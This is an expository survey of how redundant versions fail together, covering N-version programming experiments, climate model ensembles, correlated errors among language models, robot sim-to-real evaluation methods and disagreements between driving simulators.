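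On inputs that more than half of programmers get wrong, adding versions makes a majority vote more likely to fail. If 60% get an input wrong, a single program has a 60% chance of failing on it and a majority of five has a 68% chance. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs, so they tried several plausible patterns. In one, with an average failure rate of two in ten thousand, it took 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, while the formula that assumes independent failures gives five.

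The same model applies to simulators if x is a real situation and θ(x) is the share of developers whose simulator would get x wrong. A shared blind spot is then a group of situations where θ(x) is close to one.

The model assumes that all the programmers come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller later extended it to versions made by different methods, A and B, for which the probability of a joint failure is p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Two such versions would fail together less often than independent ones, which isolation alone cannot achieve. Later debugging may reduce this benefit, because testing can make each version more reliable but also make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

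### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They called it a classroom exercise without a rigorous development process, and argued that 200 acceptance tests were too few and the problem too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment with six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

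Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that none of those experiments had tested independence. Counting identical faults could not test it either, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that the six UCLA programs followed a 64-page specification that prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left less room for diversity than the short specification in their own experiment. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics then analysed 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

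The reply also reports that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting therefore reduced failures roughly 17-fold, a large benefit but far below the 600-fold reduction that independence would have given.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for this one problem. The programs were short and mostly written by people with little professional experience. Larger experiments could reduce the doubt about whether the result applies more widely, but not remove it for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of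 life-critical software, which for critical systems on airliners means about one failure in a billion hours.

AI agents can now write many versions of a program cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 inputs in a million, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

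Using different programming languages did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, mainly by outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. But at the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419, because voting cannot help when two of the three programs make the same mistake.

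### How many climate models there really are

Climate scientists have used ensembles of simulators for decades and have found that averaging them helps, up to a point. *Performance Metrics for Climate Models* (Gleckler, Taylor and Doutriaux, 2008) compared the leading models with observations of the twentieth-century climate. Different models did best on different variables, but the average of all the models beat each of them in nearly every respect. Averaging cancels opposite errors, such as when one model is too warm where another is too cold.

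Averaging climate models does not cancel the errors that most of them share. Many models produce a second band of heavy rain south of the equator in the tropical Pacific that is much stronger than the real one, and so does their average. Matching past observations is also weaker evidence of accuracy about the future, because developers adjust their models partly to fit those observations.

Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, estimated that 24 models carried about as much independent information as eight. Some of the overlap came from institutes that had contributed several models, but there were similarities across the whole collection. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate Model Genealogy*, traced part of the similarity to shared ancestry. They found that models with common code gave similar results, and that most new models closely resembled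 their own predecessors. Counting models or institutes therefore overstates the number of independent estimates.

### Whether agreement confirms a result

The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model of an animal population simplifies something. Levins argued that if models with different simplifications reach the same result, the result probably does not come from any one of them. Philosophers have debated what such agreement proves ever since.

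Orzack and Sober (1993) replied that the argument works if one of the models is known to be true, because anything they all imply must then be true. If all of them are false, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence, since they may agree only because they share an assumption. Levins answered that the shared part can have its own support from observation. Varying the rest then shows that the conclusion follows from the shared part alone.

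Agreement among simulators helps rule out only the errors they don't share. For example, if four driving simulators with different graphics all show a car braking too late, the graphics are unlikely to be the cause, but a tyre formula that all four use could be.

In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) set out conditions under which agreement among models would give special support to a prediction, for example that at least one of the models is likely to be right about it. Agreement alone could not establish that these conditions held, and Parker concluded that scientists had not shown that they did for long-term climate projections.

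### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Many tests now use language models to simulate users and software tools, so an ensemble of these simulators can find less when their errors overlap. Most measurements of this overlap come from questions with known answers. Simulating a user, such as an impatient shopper, is a different task, and errors in it are much harder to count.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

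Random picking is a low standard, since many questions include a tempting wrong option that would mislead people too. Comparing stronger and weaker models is more informative. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after adjusting for shared companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Replacing every simulator in an ensemble with a stronger model could therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing the simulators' results.

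Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question that all four tested models answered with D, although the official answer is B. But faulty keys are unlikely to explain most of the overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the average error by about 5%.

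Voting is less accurate when models share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

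Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the correlation formula for averages to nine models from seven families on tasks such as judging whether one sentence followed from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one set of questions but did worse than its best member by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two others.

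Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. The comparison favours the humans because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, so a mistake that most people make would not count. Forecasting shows a similar contrast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

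Measuring the correlation between every pair of models can still miss failures that all the models share. Suppose three models answer four questions. In the first case, all three get question one wrong, and each gets a different one of the remaining questions wrong. In the second case, all three get question one right, and a different pair gets each of the remaining questions wrong. In both cases, each model is wrong half the time, and the errors of every pair have zero correlation. Yet all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

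In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves the general result and measures the difference with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. That estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the multiple could be as low as 1.7 or as high as 3.4. To measure an ensemble's blind spot, a team therefore has to count the known failures that every member misses.

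Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of models both a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this method could certify a rate of at least 11% without an answer key. It misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

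### Different builders, data, methods or settings

Changing only a model's settings produces the least variety. In *Shared Item-Level Error*, errors correlated at about 0.91 between two runs of one model and about 0.59 between two different models. By the correlation formula, an unlimited number of runs of one model would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and an unlimited number of different models to about 1.7. Domain randomization also changes only settings, though usually more of them.

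Choosing models from different families, usually made by different companies, helps a little more. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models that answer questions about images, found lower correlations across families than within them. So did Chen and Gorbett and colleagues, who tested language models:

| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
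| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

A lower correlation does not guarantee many fewer shared mistakes. For two models that wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces how often both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairs from different families were both wrong on 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the verdicts, the pairs from different families did slightly worse.

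Differences in how models work may matter more than which companies built them. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Adding a second model helped most when one model tended to withhold a verdict and the other tended to give one. The experiment compared only six arrangements, but the result fits Littlewood and Miller's extension, in which two methods complement each other if they tend to fail on different inputs.

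Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for such differences without using an answer key. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compressed together than separately, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs whose replies shared less structure were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. Differences in the replies' meaning did not predict shared wrong answers after accounting for structure. Choosing groups of five models by the compression measure reduced wrong answers under majority vote by only about 10% compared with equally capable groups.

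None of these experiments varied only the training data, so they cannot show how much of the overlap comes from models learning from much of the same text. The HIV-testing van example suggests that using new data could matter more than having someone else build the model.

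## Robot trials run both in simulation and in reality

Robotics researchers can measure a simulator's errors directly. In a *paired trial*, they place a robot and some objects in a known arrangement, copy that arrangement into a simulator, and run the same control program on the real and simulated robots. The simulation lemma puts an upper limit on the gap between simulated and real scores, while paired trials measure the gap itself, but only for the robots and tasks tested.

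Roboticists call a robot's control program a *policy*. Most studies run several policies in both simulation and reality, then report the correlation between the policies' average scores in simulation and their average scores in reality.

### What a high correlation can hide

The usual measure is Pearson's correlation, r. If you plot each policy as a point, with its real score on one axis and its simulated score on the other, r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a line that slopes upwards, however steep or shallow.

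Four policies might succeed in 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of real trials, but in only 45%, 35%, 25% and 15% of simulated ones. The correlation would be exactly 1 and the ranking would be right, but every simulated success rate would be half the real one. A developer could use the simulation to choose the best of the four, but if the robot had to succeed at least 80% of the time, the developer would wrongly reject that policy because it scored 45% in simulation.

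*DREAM* (2026) found a milder version of this with real robots. Its simulator, a reconstruction of the real scene, ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, putting a block into a bowl and packing fruit, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Yet simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in every case but one, in which a weak policy scored the same in both. With only three policies, a random ranking would be correct on each task one time in six.

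The correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 82% | 60% |
| C | 84% | 65% |
| D | 10% | 5% |

For policies A, B and C alone, Pearson's correlation (r) is −0.5. Adding D raises it to 0.99, although the simulator is no better at telling the good policies apart. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson's correlation can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates, and reports two other measures beside it. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rankings, is 0.4 for all four policies.

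The other measure, mean maximum rank violation, accounts for how much a wrong ranking matters. For each policy, *SimFoundry* (2026) takes the largest difference in real scores between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences. In the table, the differences are 4 points for A, 2 for B, 4 for C and 0 for D, so the average is 2.5. A developer who trusted this simulator would choose A instead of C and lose 4 points of real success.

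### Two comparisons with learned simulators

The next two studies used a video model as the simulator. The model receives the robot's commands and generates the next camera images, which the policy uses to choose its next commands.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared such a simulator with RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators at different sites compare policies on real robots. They started each simulated run from the first camera images of a real RoboArena trial, let the policy act for 30 seconds, and had GPT-4o score the video from 0 to 5. Across eight policies and 4,186 runs, the average scores closely matched those on the RoboArena leaderboard: Pearson's correlation was 0.989 and Spearman's was 0.970. The comparison took 100 hours on the H100, a graphics processor.

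The correlation was lower with another judge, and lower again when the judge recorded only success or failure:

| Judge | Pearson correlation, 0–5 score | Pearson correlation, success only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.989 | 0.901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 | 0.876 |

The 0–5 scale exists partly because the video model makes mistakes, such as letting an object vanish. If that happens just as the robot touches the object, the run scores 3, so the robot is not fully penalized for the model's error. This makes the ranking fairer, but the average score is then not a success rate. The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only eight policies. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.989 runs from about 0.94 to just under 1, and for 0.944 from about 0.71 to 0.99.

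Jeon and colleagues also found that the correlation rose as they included more trials, which they attribute to the greater variety of environments and tasks. The rise could also come from reduced noise, because each extra trial added another measurement as well as a new scene. Averages from few trials are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. If noise makes up a quarter of the variance in the simulated averages, a true correlation of 1 will appear as √0.75, or 0.87. Separating the two effects would require comparing results from few scenes and from many, with the same total number of runs.

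Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images so that the robot appeared to be in a spacecraft, a mine tunnel or another extreme place. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard, so the new backgrounds hardly changed the simulated ranking. The experiment does not show whether the ranking would hold in those places, because nobody ran the robots there.

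*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) trained a small video model for each task on about 600 recordings of a robot handling the objects, which one person collected in about six hours. It then tested four types of policy on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, placing a mug on a plate, and sweeping small pieces into a tray. The tests included both finished policies and versions saved partway through training. Each policy ran from the same 20 starting arrangements per task in simulation and in reality.

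Real and simulated scores correlated strongly on all four tasks. On every task except pushing the block, the policies tended to score slightly higher in simulation, the opposite of the error in *DREAM*. Developers therefore have to check each simulator to find out whether its scores are too high or too low.

Half-trained policies usually widen the range of scores, as policy D does in the table above, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The 20 arrangements also came from the distribution on which Wang and colleagues trained the simulator, where it should be most accurate. And 20 trials measure a single policy only roughly, since a robot that succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from 27% to 73%.

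### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Paired trials can also correct a simulator's estimate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method called SureSim for estimating the real average score of one policy:

1. Draw a large number of test situations, each an object in a starting position, and build a simulated copy of every one.
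2. Run the policy in all the copies, and call each simulated score fᵢ.
3. Choose n of the situations at random, run the real robot in them, and call each real score Yᵢ. The other N situations have only a simulated score.
4. Average all the simulated scores, and add the average difference between real and simulated scores in the paired trials.

The estimate is

μ̂ = [1/(n + N)] Σ_all fᵢ + (1/n) Σ_paired (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

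The second term, the *rectifier*, estimates how much the simulator understates the real score. Any average error in the simulator enters the two terms with opposite signs, so it cancels out.

Badithela and colleagues took a robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and tested it on other objects, with partial credit for a good grasp. In 60 paired trials, the average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, so the rectifier, which is the difference between the two, was 0.058. With 700 more simulated objects, the average of all the simulated scores was about 0.175. Adding the rectifier gave a corrected estimate of about 0.233.

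SureSim makes the estimates more precise. Using the 60 real trials alone, the 90% confidence interval was 0.187 wide on average, and SureSim narrowed it to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to reach the same precision without simulation. In a second experiment with π₀, a general-purpose robot model further trained on seven objects, it needed over 20% fewer.

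Whether the method saves anything depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. With a very large number of simulated runs, the first term of the estimate is almost free of random error. What remains is the random error of the rectifier, whose variance is Var(Y − f)/n. The plain average of the real trials has variance Var(Y)/n. SureSim can therefore help only if

Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f < σ_Y²

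Here σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is their correlation across paired trials. The condition simplifies to ρ > σ_f/(2σ_Y). If real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation must exceed 0.5.

| Experiment | ρ across paired trials | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato-trained arm | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
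| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The two π₀ experiments by Badithela and colleagues were the same, with the same robot, policy and simulator, except that one left out a difficult starting position. At the remaining three, the real robot's average score was 0.983. The simulator had correctly shown that the fourth position was harder, but it could not predict the robot's occasional lapses at the other three. Without the fourth position, subtracting the simulator's scores added noise instead of removing it.

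A simulator can thus rank policies well and still not reduce the number of real trials needed to test one good policy. *RoboWorld* correlates average results across policies of different quality, while SureSim needs a correlation between single trials of the same policy. Single trials are hard to predict, partly because some policies choose their movements partly at random and a small shift in an object's position can change the outcome. Badithela and colleagues therefore used the same random seed in simulation and reality, and for each real starting position they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions.

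Running more simulations cannot overcome a low correlation between simulated and real results. When Badithela and colleagues increased the number of simulated runs for π₀ to 50,000 by reusing objects, the intervals stopped shrinking within the first 5,000. A more consistent simulator would help further, even if it were no more accurate. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) points out that the ideal simulator for this method has the same error in every trial. A simulator that scored every trial exactly 0.2 too low would be as useful as a perfect one.

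The correction also assumes that the paired situations and the extra simulated ones come from the same population. The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen goods, while the extra simulated trials used objects from an online library. In simulation, π₀ averaged 0.820 on copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The difference may be due to chance, but if the library objects are harder, the corrected estimate for the toy kitchen goods is about five percentage points too low, and the confidence interval does not account for that error.

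### Betting on the next real trial

SureSim requires a simulated copy of each real trial. Chen, Mahboob and Weng remove this requirement in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*. They use a bank of simulators, each of which contributes only the mean and variance of its predicted scores. The robot's real trials run one at a time, and before each one the method places a "bet" on whether the score will be above or below the current estimate. The size of the bet, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the trial receives.

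Each round has five steps:

1. Average the simulators' means and variances to get m and v, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted the earlier real scores well.
2. Set the bet b = λ|m − τ|/v, or 1 if that is smaller. Here τ is the current estimate, which starts at 0.5, and λ is a caution setting between 0 and 1.
3. Run the real trial and record its score, y.
4. Calculate the new estimate, τ = Σ b y / Σ b, over all the trials so far.
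5. Increase the weight of each simulator that gave the new score a high probability, and reduce the weight of the others.

The bet is large if the simulators' combined prediction is far from the current estimate and they predict little variation in the scores. This follows the Kelly rule, which gamblers and investors use to make their money grow as fast as possible. If every bet were 1, the estimate would be the ordinary average of the real scores.

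Theorem 1 of the paper gives a condition for the weighted estimate to have a smaller expected squared error than the ordinary average of n trials:

σ²/n − Σ wₜ²σₜ² > [ Σ wₜ δ(wₜ) ]²

The share wₜ is the bet on trial t divided by the sum of all the bets, and σ² is the variance of the real scores. σₜ² is the variance of the score in trial t once its share is known. δ(w) is the average score of trials with share w, minus the true mean. The left side is the reduction in variance, and the right side is the penalty for bias.

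It is not obvious how any bets could meet this condition. Each bet comes before an independent real trial, so the bet alone gives no information about the score. If the shares gave no information either, δ would be zero and every σₜ² would equal σ². The left side would then be σ²(1/n − Σ wₜ²), which is never positive, because the squares of n shares that add up to 1 must total at least 1/n. Equal weights would therefore be best, and betting could only do harm.

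However, the shares do carry information about the scores, because each bet is divided by the sum of all the bets, and later bets depend on earlier scores. For example, a bank might have a single simulator that predicts a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.2, with λ set to 1. The first bet is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If the first trial fails (0) and the second succeeds (1), the estimate becomes 0.67, which is close to the predicted 0.6, so the third bet is only 0.33. After any other pair of results, the third bet is 1. The first trial's final share is 27% if the results were failure and then success, and 20% otherwise. A share of 27% therefore shows that the first trial failed, even though the first bet did not depend on its result.

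The theory in the paper does not fully explain where the gain comes from. Theorem 2 shows that Kelly bets approximately weight each trial by the inverse of its variance given everything known before the trial. For independent trials of the same robot under the same conditions, that variance is constant, so the weighted average is just the ordinary average. Any improvement must therefore come from how later bets respond to earlier scores. The estimate changes quickly while it is far from the simulators' prediction and slowly once it is close, so it tends to settle near that prediction. This makes the estimate more accurate if the prediction is good and less accurate otherwise.

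The method also keeps a running total, called wealth, which starts at 1 and grows when the bets point in the right direction. If the bets have no predictive value, wealth has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 by the end of a fixed-length test. High wealth is evidence that the simulators have predictive value. The paper cautions that wealth does not give the probability that the estimate beats the ordinary average.

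### The robot arm and the unrelated simulators

In one experiment, a small robot arm moved a bucket to a target about 10 centimetres away, and cameras measured the bucket's final distance from the target. The bank consisted of made-up probability distributions between 0 and 1, in sets of 17, 35, 94 and 172, with no model of the arm, the bucket or the task. The researchers ran 119 real trials to establish the true average error and checked how well each method estimated it from 30 consecutive trials.

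Most of the banks gave better estimates than the ordinary average, especially in the later rounds. The exception was the bank of 17, which the researchers had deliberately skewed towards low values. They repeated the comparison for 90 sets of 30 consecutive trials, but these overlap heavily, since 119 trials contain only three separate sets of 30. The true average also came from those 119 trials. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence for the method than 90 independent comparisons would be.

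Chen, Mahboob and Weng suggest that a simulator that is "wrong but informative" may be more useful than one that closely copies reality. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because each simulator supplies only a mean and a variance. A large bank of varied distributions therefore amounts to a list of guesses covering most of the possible answers, and the real trials show which guesses are close. Such a bank can work without containing any information about robots. The skewed bank failed because it left out the part of the range that contained the answer.

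In another experiment, the researchers treated one fixed version of MuJoCo, a physics engine, as reality, and estimated how accurately a simulated humanoid robot followed commands to walk in a given direction. One bank held ten related simulators, which were MuJoCo versions with randomized settings such as friction and mass, and none matched the "real" one. The unrelated distributions often did better in the first few rounds, which the researchers attribute largely to noisy or lucky guesses, but the MuJoCo bank gave the best practical estimates in the later rounds. The researchers advise against replacing simulators built for a task with synthetic distributions.

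A perfect simulator would be at least as useful as any inaccurate one, because a developer could run it a million times and read off the answer. But nobody knows in advance whether a simulator is accurate. A varied bank of simulators is a reasonable choice when no good simulator exists, as with this arm, which had learned its task from human demonstrations on the real robot. That does not make the bank better than a good simulator.

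### Certificates that hold with any simulators

The betting estimate is a single number with no margin of error. The note *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, June 2026) adapted the method to produce an interval. Chen and Weng's August paper on certificates developed the theory and tested it. A *certificate* is an interval that contains the true average score with a stated probability, here 95%.

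To build one, they run a separate betting game against every possible value of the average. For a candidate value c, wealth starts at 1 and changes after each real score:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + stake × (y − c)]

If c is the true average, the game is fair, and wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method discards every candidate whose wealth reaches 20, and the certificate covers the remaining values. The simulators set only the stakes. A poor bank of simulators makes the stakes inefficient, so wrong candidates take longer to discard and the interval is wider, but the game is still fair when c is the true average. The guarantee therefore holds for any bank, and testers may look at the results after every trial and stop whenever they like. It assumes that the trials are independent and take place under the same conditions.

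The August paper also shows that, to give a narrow certificate, a bank should include at least one simulator with nearly the right mean and variance. Adding simulators makes such a match more likely, and the penalty for sorting through them grows only with the logarithm of their number. Accuracy therefore helps, but only accuracy about the score. This resembles the third of the four standards that Dann and colleagues ranked, under which every relevant program should get nearly the right score, but here it applies to a single program.

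Chen and Weng tested the certificates on synthetic data and on three kinds of physical robot: a humanoid following joystick commands, a wheeled robot with an arm, and a four-legged robot that had to stay upright against a swinging weight. On average, the certificates were 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, with a spread of 16 percentage points. They were about 32% narrower with at most 30 real trials, and 10% narrower with at most ten. These figures are averages over all nine methods, so the advantage over the best one is smaller.

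A deliberately biased bank of seven distributions still made the certificates 22.9% narrower on average, but the spread was 60 points, which implies that some became wider. A few relevant simulators can work about as well as hundreds of irrelevant ones. For the humanoid, three MuJoCo versions that differed in properties such as joint damping did about as well as the much larger synthetic banks (the largest in the study had 756 members), and they narrowed the interval faster in the early trials.

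### Variety in training

The idea that inaccurate simulators can be useful comes from training, where engineers deliberately vary their simulators. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated images with random colours, textures and lighting, so that a real camera image would look like one more variation. This method is called domain randomization. In 2018 Peng and colleagues randomized the physics of a simulated robot arm instead. By 2019 Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI had trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube in simulations whose range of conditions widened automatically as the hand improved.

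Domain randomization usually varies the settings of one physics engine, whereas *PolySim* (2025) trains a humanoid robot's controller in several engines at once. That controller succeeded 52.8% more often in MuJoCo than one trained only in another engine, IsaacSim. It also worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training, but the 52.8% figure measures transfer between simulators, not improvement on the real robot.

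Even if varied simulations improve training, they may not improve testing, because the two have different aims. Training can succeed if the robot learns to cope with a range of conditions that includes the real ones, without anyone knowing which those are. Testers have to predict how a finished robot will perform in the real conditions. For example, a robot might succeed 95% of the time on the real floor, 75% on a stickier one and 40% on a slippery one. Practice on all three floors could make it more reliable, but a test that mixes them equally would give a success rate of 70%, which is 25 points too low. If the real floor is never slippery, many of the failures in the test will be false alarms.

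Varied simulations can be used to train robots or to test them, and the two uses need different evidence. Engineers can judge the training by whether the robot works in reality, which it may do even if every simulated score was wrong. To judge a test, they have to compare its simulated scores with real ones. Varied training may reduce the need for varied tests, since a single inaccurate simulator can still predict the real score of a robot that copes with many conditions.

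Of these studies, Chen and Weng's humanoid experiment comes closest to a fair comparison between one detailed simulator and several rough ones. But its three simulators were versions of one engine, and it did not compare them with one more detailed simulator given the same resources.

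## Driving tests repeated across several simulators

Researchers have run the same driving-software tests in simulators built by different teams, and the results often conflict. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Lev Sorokin, Matteo Biagiola and Andrea Stocco give an example with a neural network that uses camera images to keep a car in its lane. On a 70-metre virtual road that bends right, then left, then gently right again, the car stays in its lane to the end in the Udacity simulator but leaves it in two others, BeamNG and Donkey. The study didn't use a physical car, so it can't show which result is right.

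Physics is one likely cause of such conflicts. BeamNG represents a car as masses joined by springs, so the car can bend, while Udacity and Donkey treat it as a rigid body. The Udacity car also could not steer as sharply as the other two. Differences in the images matter as well. In BeamNG, but not in the other simulators, the car often moved into the left lane just before the end of a road, perhaps because the images showed the road stopping. Timing is another possible cause, because the car keeps moving while the simulator and the driving model exchange images and steering commands, so a late command changes its path.

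Even a single simulator can give different results when it runs the same test twice. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails for no visible reason. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency among the causes. Concurrency means that parts of a program run at the same time and may finish in a different order on each run.

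Estimates of how many driving tests are flaky vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. Researchers comparing simulators therefore have to repeat their tests, or they may mistake chance for a difference between the simulators.

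### One pedestrian in two commercial simulators

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, compared two simulators that the car industry uses, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. They used a straight, almost empty road with one pedestrian crossing from the right, to limit differences between the simulators' results.

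A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed, looking for dangerous encounters. Forty searches in each simulator produced 400 scenarios apiece, all of them collisions or near misses. Borg and colleagues counted a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. PreScan produced 229 violations and Pro-SiVIC 236, so by this count the simulators look interchangeable. But when the researchers ran each scenario in the other simulator, many violations disappeared:

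| Simulator that found the violation | Violations | Also violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, they still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. In 38 scenarios, PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed her in Pro-SiVIC.

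A team that searched for violations in Pro-SiVIC and kept only those that also occurred in PreScan would keep nine out of ten, but if it searched in PreScan and checked in Pro-SiVIC, it would keep only a third. Without a test on a real car, the team would not know whether the violations it discarded were false alarms or real failures.

Results from the two simulators also suggested different faults to engineers. In PreScan, most violations occurred when the car's speed exceeded 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed distinguished most violations from scenarios without one. The only finding consistent across both simulators was that PeVi failed in every scenario at 72 km/h or more.

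Some measurements were more consistent between the simulators than others. When the researchers repeated Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the pedestrian's closest distance to PeVi's warning zone changed by at most a metre in 87% of cases, but the shortest time to collision changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49%. PeVi records a time of four seconds if its sensor never detects the pedestrian or the pedestrian stays far away, so a small change in the scene can change the recorded time a lot. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and basing tests on measures that depend less on how a simulator works internally.

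About one in five messages from the simulator, Pro-SiVIC, never reached the system being tested, PeVi, because PeVi was running too slowly to receive them all. The researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result, which they found removed the effect of the lost messages.

### Digital siblings

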